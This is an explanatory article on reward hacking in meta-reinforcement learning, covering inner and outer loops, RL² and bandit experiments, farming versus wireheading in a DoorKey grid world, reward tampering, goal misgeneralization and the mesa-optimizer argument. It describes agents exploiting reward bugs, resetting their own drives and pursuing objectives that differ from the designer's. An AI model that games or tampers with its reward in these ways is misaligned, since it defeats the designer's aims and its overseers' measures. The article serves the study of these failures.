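# Reward gaming in agents that learn their own learning algorithm

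## Two loops of learning and the places where a reward can sit

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using a number called the reward that it receives after its actions. People normally write the learning procedure by hand, and the program uses it to learn one task. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), a slow training process across many tasks produces part or all of the learning procedure. The result is itself a learner, and it learns faster than the process that trained it.

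Agents in ordinary RL often score well on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. This is harder to define when one learner is inside another, because several numbers could each be called the agent's reward, and the agent can exploit one of them while doing exactly what another was meant to encourage.

### Agent, policy, reward, episode

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The reward is a number produced after each action. An episode is one run at the task, from a starting state to an end, after which the world resets.

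DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, has all of these. Metoyer (2026) used an 8-by-8 version in *Satisfied, Not Solving* to study agents that exploit their own rewards. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of squares and has seven actions. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the time limit of 640 steps, and everything else earns nothing. In a typical layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98, while an agent that reaches the goal by chance at step 600 earns about 0.16.

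### The outer loop and the inner loop

Beck and colleagues treat an RL algorithm as a function that maps data from past episodes to a policy. Ordinary RL uses a fixed function to learn the policy, whereas meta-RL learns the function itself. The outer loop is the process that learns the function, which may be gradient descent, evolution or some other search. The inner loop is the learned function running on a task. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical RL, describes the two loops as a two-level optimization, with a set of parameters for each level.

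A lifetime, or trial, is the time the inner loop spends on one task, and it can span many episodes. In a meta-RL version of DoorKey, each task might be a new layout that stays the same for a lifetime of ten episodes. The agent has to search for the key in the first episode, but a good learner walks straight to it in the other nine.

Beck and colleagues give the objective of the outer loop as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{\tau\in D_{K:H}}G(\tau)\;\middle|\;f_\theta,\,M\right]\right],\qquad G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

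The formula for J(θ) is easiest to read from the inside out. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. G(τ) is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over one episode τ. D is the record of a lifetime of H episodes, and K marks the first episode whose return counts. M is a task, which the outer loop draws from a distribution of tasks p(M). The inner loop is f_θ, where θ stands for the parameters the outer loop sets. The two 𝔼 symbols average over tasks and over the lifetimes that could occur when f_θ runs on a given task. The outer loop searches for the θ that maximizes J(θ).

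The choice of K affects how the agent explores. With K = 0, every episode counts, so a DoorKey agent has to search for the key without wasting steps. With K = 1, the first episode doesn't count, and the agent can use all of it to map the layout. *METTA* (2026), a meta-RL method, uses the same kind of objective and then tests the learner on unknown tasks from the same distribution.

The formula counts return and nothing else. It does not require the inner loop to aim at r_t, or to aim at anything.

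### Learning in memory and learning in weights

An inner loop can learn without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network as the inner loop. The network's memory is a hidden state that it carries from each step to the next. At every step it receives the environment's current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The memory lasts across episodes within a trial and resets when a new trial starts. The outer loop, an ordinary RL algorithm, adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over whole trials. The weights stay fixed within a trial, so the agent stores what it learns about the environment in its memory. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can also learn in context by looking back over the record of past steps.

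A meta-RL agent receives its last reward as an input because, as Beck and colleagues explain, it does not know which task it faces and so does not know the reward function. The rewards it has just received are its evidence about both.

In the other family of designs, the weights change during a lifetime. The simplest case is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), in which the outer loop learns only good starting weights. The inner loop is one or two steps of policy gradient, a standard method that makes actions more likely if high returns followed them.

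The outer loop can also learn the signal that drives the changes. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, start each lifetime with a random policy. Writing φ for the policy's weights and θ for what the outer loop learns, the update is

$$\phi_{k+1}=\phi_k+\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\bar\gamma^{\,t}\,r_\theta(\text{history up to } t+1)\right],$$

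where α is the step size, $\bar\gamma$ is a discount factor, and r_θ is a recurrent network that reads everything that has happened in the lifetime and puts out a number. The policy trains on that number alone. The outer loop differentiates through the policy's updates and adjusts θ so that the lifetime's *task* reward goes up. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) go further in DiscoRL, where a network supplies the entire loss function from which agents update both their policies and their predictions. On several benchmarks the resulting algorithm beats or matches the best that people have designed. The optimizer, too, can come from an outer loop, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes.

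Zheng and colleagues found that RL² did better than their learned reward on familiar gridworlds, since its network had already been trained to navigate them. When they swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did poorly, but new agents could still learn from the learned reward. Even agents that used a different learning algorithm could learn from it. The researchers concluded that a policy captures "how" to behave and a reward captures "what" to strive for. In one of their worlds, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open boxes of uncertain value. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. A reward that influences new agents this much would presumably also lead them to exploit its loopholes.

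### Four things that pass for the inner reward

The **outer reward** is the score that the training program computes, usually over a whole lifetime, and uses to change θ. The agent may never see the total. Suppose a programmer scores DoorKey lifetimes by how often the door opens, assuming that opening doors indicates progress. The outer loop will then favour learners that find the door quickly and open and close it until time runs out, even if they have no notion of a score.

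**Observed reward.** *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines the observed reward as the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. The environment computes it. In a design like RL², it changes the agent's memory, and through the memory its next actions, but not its weights. Suppose that in one layout a bug gives a reward of 1 for bumping into a certain wall. The agent bumps into it by accident, observes the reward, and learns in context to exploit the bug, spending its remaining episodes at the wall.

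In most experiments, the reward the network observes is also the number the outer loop adds up, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can differ. If a fault fed the network a 1 at every step during training while the outer loop kept counting goals, the network would learn to ignore that input. For this kind of agent, a high observed reward is evidence about the task, and it is worth pursuing only to the extent that it correlated with outer reward in training.

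An **intrinsic reward** changes the weights of the inner learner. It comes from a designer's formula, a search (as with evolved reward functions) or a learned network such as r_θ. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term only for rewards that depend solely on what an agent observes during its lifetime, while Zheng and colleagues apply it to any signal that helps the agent learn, in contrast to the extrinsic reward that defines the task.

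Metoyer's version imitates hunger. The DoorKey agent has three needs: to see something new, to grasp something and to open something. Each starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the matching event occurs. With h for the list of needs, the reward is the drop in total drive,

$$r^{\text{int}}_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}),\qquad D(h)=\sum_k h_k^2 ,$$

and Metoyer adds it to the task reward. Picking up the key at the start takes the need to grasp from 0.5 to 0 and pays roughly 0.25. The need then grows back, so an agent that drops the key can collect again for picking it up, without going anywhere near the door.

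The trained network computes the **internal objective**, if there is one, and this objective determines which plan the agent chooses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained model that does this is a mesa-optimizer, though training does not necessarily produce one.

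*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows what a mismatched objective might look like from outside. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests. The surplus keys earned nothing and the delay lowered its discounted return, so the agent was not exploiting any reward. To game an internal objective in the strict sense, an agent would have to satisfy its own measure of the goal by doing something that scores the same on that measure as achieving the real goal. For example, a DoorKey agent might seek out a yellow tile because its network registers the tile as a key.

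### Reward hacking, farming and wireheading

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from a proxy, which the agent optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is so strong that, if the agent may use any policy, including random mixtures of actions, no two different rewards meet it unless one of them is constant. The DoorKey agent that swings the door for points is a clear case of reward hacking, as are both exploits that Metoyer distinguishes.

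Farming means repeating a rewarded event in the world for its own sake. The DoorKey agent farms when it drops the key and picks it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need. Wireheading means acting on the reward channel itself. Metoyer rewired DoorKey's "done" action, which normally does nothing, to reset all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.75, the entire starting drive, without moving anything in the grid. The farming agent still has to pick up the key, which is the event the designer chose to reward.

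Within wireheading, Everitt and colleagues also distinguish between changing the program that computes the reward and changing the information that the program reads. Metoyer's button is the second kind because it changes the needs but not the formula. An agent that rewrote the formula to return 1 at every step would be tampering with the reward function. Authors use the term "wireheading" differently. Everitt and colleagues note its use for tampering with the function, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) ties it to the observation channel and counts it as a subset of reward hacking. Here, the term covers both kinds of change.

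The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better reward model can in principle fix the exploitation of a badly specified reward, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. In DoorKey, rewarding the agent for the key only once per episode would stop it from farming the key, but the button would still work.

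### Three explanations of one exploit

A DoorKey agent that earns a fixed bonus each time it picks up the key might finish training with a habit of dropping the key and picking it up again twenty times an episode. This habit has at least three possible explanations.

One way reward gaming can arise is through selection by the outer loop. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, say that an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise performance, and revealed to a learner when that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Dropping the key earns no immediate reward, so the incentive stays hidden from an inner learner that optimises only its next reward. An outer loop that compares whole lifetimes does register the gain. Population-based training, for example, trains many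 learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best, so a learner that drops keys by chance would leave more copies.

The agent may instead follow a rule of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues point out that plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything. A network could similarly collect the bonus without representing it, by following the rule "if a key is in front of you, pick it up; if you hold one and see no door, drop it".

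An agent may also pursue the reward as a goal, predicting which actions will bring it and choosing them for that reason. Researchers call a language model reward-seeking when it conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Selection can be true together with either a rule or a goal, because it concerns how the habit arose, while the other two concern what produces it now. An experimenter can test for selection by removing the outer loop, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the habit still appears. Telling a rule from a goal is harder. Suppose the bonus moves from picking up keys to closing doors. An agent with a fixed rule about keys will keep picking them up, while an agent that pursues the bonus will switch once it has seen the new reward. But a meta-trained agent that follows a rule may switch too, because training on many tasks can instil a broader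 rule, "repeat whatever was last rewarded". Better evidence of a goal would be an exploit that no training task rewarded and that the agent could foresee only from knowing how its reward is computed.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that counts observed behaviour as goal-directed if a mixture of agents that each optimize some reward predicts it better than a mixture of fixed policies does. The test provides useful evidence, but only from behaviour, and for Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

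Training often does not determine which motivations an agent learns. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* estimates how strongly selection favours a pattern of thought from the actions it leads to and their effects, so patterns that lead to the same actions with the same effects are favoured equally. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three families of motivation that can all fit training equally well: seeking selection itself or something close to it, such as reward; seeking a consequence of having influence after training; and a mix of motivations less closely tied to selection that together happen to produce the right behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

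A good experiment therefore needs a setting in which the candidates behave differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such settings for a maze of keys and chests. In many layouts, an agent that values keys for their own sake acts much like one that values only chests. With ten keys and three chests, however, the agent that values keys usually makes long detours for keys that will never open a chest.

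## What a meta-trained agent learns and how it explores

An RL² agent keeps learning after its weights stop changing. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed almost the same design and tested it on problems small enough to show what the trained network had learned. Most of these were bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives whatever reward that arm gives.

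A two-armed bandit is enough to explain the training. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2. A coin toss at the start of each lifetime decides which is which, and the agent doesn't see the result. Each lifetime lasts 100 pulls.

### Why the training produces a learner

At first the weights are random, so the agent pulls at random and earns 0.5 per pull. At every step, the network takes its last action and reward as input and outputs a probability for each arm. After the lifetime, the outer loop computes which pulls led to more reward than expected and changes the weights to make those pulls more likely.

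A preference for the left arm doesn't help on average, because the left arm is the good one in only half of lifetimes and the weight changes cancel out. A connection between the latest reward and the next pull helps in every lifetime. Gradient descent can find this connection because it traces the effect of each weight back through the memory. A success at pull 9 can therefore change how the network stores a reward at pull 3. After thousands of lifetimes, the weights hold a procedure for using rewards. If the experimenter then freezes the weights, the agent's choices still improve within each lifetime.

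Wang and colleagues tested this on a harder two-armed bandit, where each arm's chance of giving a reward could be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. They trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units for 20,000 lifetimes, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. These results average the best five of 100 training settings, so they show what the method can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. Altering that input at test time would presumably change what the agent learned.

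A meta-trained agent learns a procedure suited to the tasks it was trained on. Agents trained on linked arms, where one arm's chance of reward is 1 minus the other's, learned to treat a loss on one arm as evidence that the other was more likely to give a reward. They did better on linked arms than agents trained on independent arms, but worse on independent ones.

The quality of the learned procedure also depends on how well the outer loop searches. With 50 independent arms and only 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues found that RL² earned 6.8 on average, against 6.5 for an approximate Gittins index. With 500 pulls, it earned less than the index, 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it matched the index, so the network could represent a better procedure than the one RL had found.

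### Counting the evidence or following the last result

In the two-armed bandit with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the first pull earns 0.5 on average. Suppose the agent pulls the left arm and wins. A win is four times as likely from the good arm as from the bad one, so the left arm is now the good one with probability 0.8. Pulling it again earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. After a loss, the right arm is the good one with probability 0.8, so switching to it also earns 0.68 on average.

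This suggests staying with an arm after a win and switching after a loss. The agent has to remember only its last pull, but its average score never exceeds 0.68, because a single result points to the wrong arm one time in five, however long the agent has been playing.

The Bayes-optimal strategy earns the most on average, given how the tasks arise and everything the agent has observed. For this bandit, let d be the number of results that favour the left arm (wins on the left and losses on the right) minus the number that favour the right arm. The odds that the left arm is the good one are 4^d to 1. The optimal strategy is to pull left when d is positive, right when it is negative, and either when it is zero. The average reward on each pull is as follows.

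| Strategy | Pull 1 | Pulls 2–3 | Pulls 4–5 | Pulls 6–7 | Pulls 8–9 | Pull 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 6.62 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 7.21 |

Over 100 pulls, the simple rule earns about 67.8 and the optimal strategy about 79.2, while an agent that knew the answer from the start would earn 80.

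For the first three pulls the simple rule is optimal, so no more elaborate rule would score higher in an outer loop that trained on lifetimes of three pulls. *Learning Not to Learn*, by Lange and Sprekeler, studied more generally when an agent benefits from learning within its lifetime and when a hard-coded heuristic is better. The answer depended on the length of the lifetime, the uncertainty of the environment and the complexity of the task.

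In longer lifetimes, an experimenter can distinguish the two strategies by the agent's behaviour. If the agent wins four times on the left arm and then loses once, the simple rule switches to the right arm. The optimal strategy stays on the left, because d = 3 gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of that arm. In general, the experimenter can keep the last result the same, vary the earlier ones, and see whether the next choice changes.

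Many rules lie between these two. One family, which psychologists call Rescorla–Wagner learning, keeps a running estimate V of each arm's value and updates it by V ← V + α(r − V) after a reward r. With a learning rate α of 1, only the last result counts, while a small α gives earlier results more weight. Wang and colleagues trained agents on bandits whose probabilities changed during the lifetime, quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others. The agent had only its rewards to tell it which kind of lifetime it was in. It beat a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed rate, 0.5. When the researchers fitted the formula to the agent's choices, the estimated α was higher in the fast-changing lifetimes. These results rule out the simple rule and any running average with a fixed rate.

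Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect something close to the optimum. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, they argued that an agent that fully optimizes a meta-learning objective is Bayes-optimal, because averaging over sampled tasks approximates the average that defines Bayes-optimality. The theory also predicts that the network's memory keeps the summary of past evidence that an optimal agent would need, such as the count d.

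*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested both predictions on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions. The trained agents' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. To compare internal states, the researchers trained a second network to translate the agent's memory states into those of the optimal agent, and found that the translated states produced the same outputs. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the trained network stores details that an optimal agent discards. For example, an optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the trained network may not be.

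The states alone are weak evidence, since the states of untrained networks often translated about as well. A large random network tends to keep a trace of everything that enters it. The match between outputs better supports the view that the trained agents track evidence and don't just react to the last result. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal strategy and training reaches it.

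### In-context learning in transformers

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced an in-context learner without using reward to train it. They first ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the complete learning histories, from early failures to later successes. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions get better over the course of a history, the transformer has to model that improvement to predict them well. On a new task, the transformer improved over successive episodes with its weights fixed, and it needed less data than the algorithm that had generated the histories.

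*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that the transformer had learned to do RL. It suggests that the transformer might copy a previous run when that run went well. Copying would preserve a success but could improve on it only by luck, so stronger evidence of learned RL would be an agent that combines lessons from several failures into a run it has never made.

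For one part of RL, mathematicians can say exactly what a transformer could be computing. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard method for estimating the value of a state, which is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the method computes the error

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

and shifts V(s) by a fraction of it. If V(s) is 0.2, V(s′) is 0.6, r is 0 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.34, and a step size of 0.5 raises V(s) to 0.37. Repeated over many transitions, this passes information about a reward back to the states that lead to it.

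A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, with suitable weights, each layer carries out one round of TD updates over the transitions in the context. In 2025, Jiuqi Wang and colleagues proved that such weights can be globally optimal for an RL training objective. Both proofs simplified the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that decides how much each item in the context influences another. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, removed the simplification and used the standard softmax attention of working models. In their construction, layer l changes the value estimate of a state s by

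$$v_{l+1}(s)=v_l(s)+\sum_{k}K_k(s)\,\delta^{(l)}_k ,$$

where δ_k is the TD error of the k-th transition in the context, and K_k(s) is the attention weight, which is larger when that transition began in a state similar to s. Attention therefore decides which past experiences count as relevant to s, and depth takes the place of repeated training. In a test on 300 random tasks with a 15-layer network, the estimates became more accurate as the context grew. Xie and colleagues also proved that their weights minimize a pretraining loss, which explains why training can find them.

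The estimates are guaranteed to converge only if most of each state's attention is on itself, more than 95 percent when γ is 0.9. All of these proofs concern the values of states under a fixed policy, not choosing actions. They show that a network with frozen weights can contain a running prediction of future observed reward. An agent that pursued reward by planning would need something like this prediction, but a network can predict reward without pursuing it.

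### The dispute over algorithms that emerge

In 2020, these results started an argument among AI safety researchers. Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* reported an interview with Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper. Botvinick described starting with one learning algorithm and seeing another emerge "out of thin air". His group concluded that three conditions are enough for this to happen: a system with memory, an RL algorithm that trains its weights, and a sequence of similar tasks.

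Botvinick's group thinks the brain works this way too, with the dopamine system slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then runs a faster learning algorithm in its own activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports later evidence that fits this account. In a task where the better choice kept reversing, learning from one session to the next relied on changes to synapses in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on activity circulating there.

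Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that none of this should surprise anyone who knows basic RL theory. The best policy in a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and RL usually finds good policies. Shah accepted calling such reward-dependent behaviour learning, but he denied that it was evidence of mesa-optimization in the sense of a network that searches through options, because one can't tell from behaviour in training which algorithm produced it. Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", agreed that the result was not evidence about internal structure.

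Scholl replied that one of the experiments had tested for planning. In the two-step task, action A usually leads to room 1 and action B usually leads to room 2. One room gives a reward far more often than the other, and which room that is changes between lifetimes. Suppose the agent takes B, lands in room 1 by an unlikely transition, and receives a reward. A learner that just repeats rewarded actions will choose B again, whereas a planner will switch to A because it is the more reliable way to reach room 1. Wang and colleagues' agent switched to A, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

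This evidence is weaker than it looks because the transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training. The network could have stored the rule "after a reward in room 1, take A; after no reward there, take B" and followed it without looking ahead. Redrawing the transition probabilities for every lifetime would make that rule fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern has other interpretations.

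Scholl also found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' maze agent could find its target without searching. In small mazes, its average path shortened from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. It had trained on two episodes per maze, and when it got three more, its paths became slightly longer again. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and started exploring again. Remembering the target's location would explain these results at least as well as planning on an internal map would.

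The optimal strategy for the 0.8/0.2 bandit is both a policy with memory that follows a simple rule and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. It keeps a single number, d, and checks its sign. It counts as an RL algorithm by Beck and colleagues' definition because it turns rewards into better behaviour. The experiments show that trained networks use more than their last result and can adjust how quickly they learn, but they don't show that the networks compare plans against a goal.

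An agent can exploit a faulty reward without making such a comparison. An agent that only counts wins and losses could learn to use a bug like the wall that gives reward in DoorKey, without representing reward as something to pursue.

### Exploration as a means to outer reward

The two-armed bandit never requires exploration, because pulling either arm gives the same amount of information. In most tasks, though, an agent must sometimes choose an action for the information it gives. RL² has no separate incentive for this. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore is implicit in the objective, because an agent that must maximize reward over several episodes does better if it finds out early what kind of task it is in.

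Wang and colleagues built a bandit in which an agent can give up immediate reward for information. Nine of the eleven arms give a reward of 1, and one, the target, gives 5. The remaining arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm is the target. Each lifetime lasts five pulls. On the first pull, the informative arm gives 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. The trained agent nevertheless pulled the informative arm first and then the target four times, earning an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one and staying with the target once found would earn an average of 11.

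In this case the agent gave up immediate reward for information because doing so increased the outer reward. To test whether this behaviour has become a habit, one could put the agent at its fifth and last pull with the target still unrevealed. Information can no longer help it at that point, so an agent that explores only for the sake of later reward should avoid the informative arm.

Outer loops don't always find such strategies. Norman and Clune, in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2024), tested RL² on a bandit in which the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0 across tasks, but usually at least one gives more than 0.5. With 100 pulls, the best plan is to look for that arm and then keep pulling it. Four of five RL² training runs produced agents that only ever pulled the first arm, for a total reward of 50. RL² did well when the first arm's reward was lowered to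 0, even though this change could only reduce the reward available.

Norman and Clune attribute the failure to the order in which the skills develop. An untrained agent can't exploit what it finds, because it doesn't reliably return to an excellent arm after discovering one. Each pull of an unknown arm therefore loses 0.5 reward on average and brings no later gain. The outer loop trains the agent to stop exploring, and without exploring it never gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit.

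This also suggests why Wang and colleagues' agent escaped the trap. It gave up only 0.85 in reward by pulling the informative arm instead of choosing randomly among the others, and each later pull of the target gained 3.6. Even an agent that used the information poorly, on just one later pull in ten, would gain more than it lost by exploring.

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, trains two policies. The exploit policy tries to get the highest return in a single episode, given a record of earlier exploration. The explore policy produces that record, and its training favours episodes after which the exploit policy does better than before. Its training ignores the reward it earns itself, so low reward early on doesn't discourage further exploration. After training, First-Explore tests different numbers of exploring episodes before a permanent switch to exploitation, and keeps the number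 that gives the highest total reward.

They compared it with RL² and two later methods, VariBAD, which maintains an explicit estimate of which task it faces, and HyperX, which adds a temporary bonus for novelty. They tested the agents on the bandit and two kinds of maze. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent can't see its surroundings, and each treasure gives a random reward between −4 and 2. The first visit to a treasure gives −1 on average. Only a third of treasures are worth returning to, and these give an average of 1 per visit, so trying a new treasure is worthwhile on average only if there is time for more than three return visits. In Ray Maze, the agent navigates by distance readings towards places that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise.

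| Average total reward | Bandit with a sure arm | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not compared | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not compared | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

First-Explore also beat UCB and Thompson sampling on the bandit, where they scored 116.8 and 123.3 respectively. In Ray Maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64, the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin in place, which avoids every penalty. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA, DeepMind's large adaptive agent from 2023, has a similar weakness, because its developers observed that it always maximized the return of the current episode.

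An agent that spins in place to avoid penalties, or pulls a safe lever for 100 turns, is not hacking its reward, though it may look that way. Reward hacking requires a high score, and these agents score badly on the total that their training was supposed to maximize. They have no loophole to exploit, since exploring is better by both the outer reward and the designer's aim. They fail because the outer loop's search follows the local slope. At each stage of training, the agent exploits so poorly that exploring a little less raises its total. The search also fell short in Duan and colleagues' work, where the network could imitate the Gittins index but RL couldn't find an equally good strategy.

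The verdict would change if the designer wanted something other than the total reward. Suppose a company uses the bandit to learn which of several medicines works best, and rewards the agent for each patient who recovers. An agent that always prescribes a familiar, fairly good medicine might earn a high reward over a short trial, but the company would learn nothing about the other medicines.

First-Explore creates a similar gap by design. Because the explore policy ignores its own rewards, penalties barely restrain it. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef whose mistakes while experimenting with a new recipe endanger people or damage the kitchen. If its experiments led to better meals later, the explore policy would score well on its training signal while doing what the designer added the penalties to prevent. They propose also training the explore policy to avoid safety risks,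 which would again penalize some kinds of exploration.

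## Whether the learned learner has an objective of its own

A network that counts wins and losses has a procedure for learning, but it may not have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument that training can give a model a goal, and that this goal may differ from the outer reward. The argument covers any trained model, though they named RL² and Wang and colleagues' bandit agents as the research that seemed closest to producing what they described. It has three premises and a conclusion:

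1. Training can produce a model that itself optimizes, by searching through possible actions or plans.
2. Such a model has an objective, which it uses to rank the options it searches through.
3. Training selects the model by its results on the training tasks, and never inspects the objective.
4. The objective can therefore differ from the outer reward, so that the model does well in training and then competently pursues something else.

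The conclusion is about what can happen, so one clear example would establish it. How often it happens depends on how well the premises describe ordinary training.

### Whether training produces a search

Some tasks don't need a search. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no reason to produce anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when the tasks vary a lot, and they illustrate this with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The outer loop has P bits to spend on N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. If it spends everything on tuning the policies directly, each task gets P/N bits. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a model that does x bits of optimization by itself on whatever task it meets. Each task then gets

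$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

The second term is not divided by N, because the learned model can direct all of its own optimization at the current task. Suppose P is 5,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 tasks, tuning alone gives 500 bits per task, and the best mixture, at x = 5, gives 502.5. With 100 tasks, tuning alone gives 50 bits per task, and the best mixture, at x = 50, gives 75. Meta-RL trains on varied tasks by design, so by this calculation it should favour inner optimization. The calculation assumes, however, that building an optimizer takes the same amount of optimization regardless of the number of tasks.

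One objection to the first premise is that search is slow. A network that can store a good rule can answer immediately, so limits on computing favour the rule. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. When training uses far more computing than running the model does, they expect training to do most of the optimization and leave behind well-tuned heuristics. Gradient descent may also fail to reach a search algorithm, because a partly formed one may be useless. RL² agents missed good exploration strategies for a similar reason.

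In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by ordinary RL, with no planner built in. They found its plans in its memory, which consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The network builds paths from both ends, starting at the boxes and at the targets. Negative numbers spread back from obstacles and delete dead ends, and when two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

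Interventions support this account. When the researchers repeatedly erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent choose a different move in 86.3 percent of cases. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the plan improves with more computation and that the agent often paces about before acting, which gives it time to refine the plan.

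Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and found that its objective differs slightly from the outer reward. The game subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the values the network computes along a path don't depend on the path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because it connects to its target first. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

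The first premise therefore holds in at least one case. The second half of the definition, an objective represented inside the network, fits this case less well, because the same numbers represent both the plan and its evaluation. The result also doesn't carry over to agents like RL². The Sokoban network has one fixed goal and doesn't have to learn from rewards during its lifetime. A bandit agent does have to learn from them, but it can do so by keeping a running count.

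### Search and control

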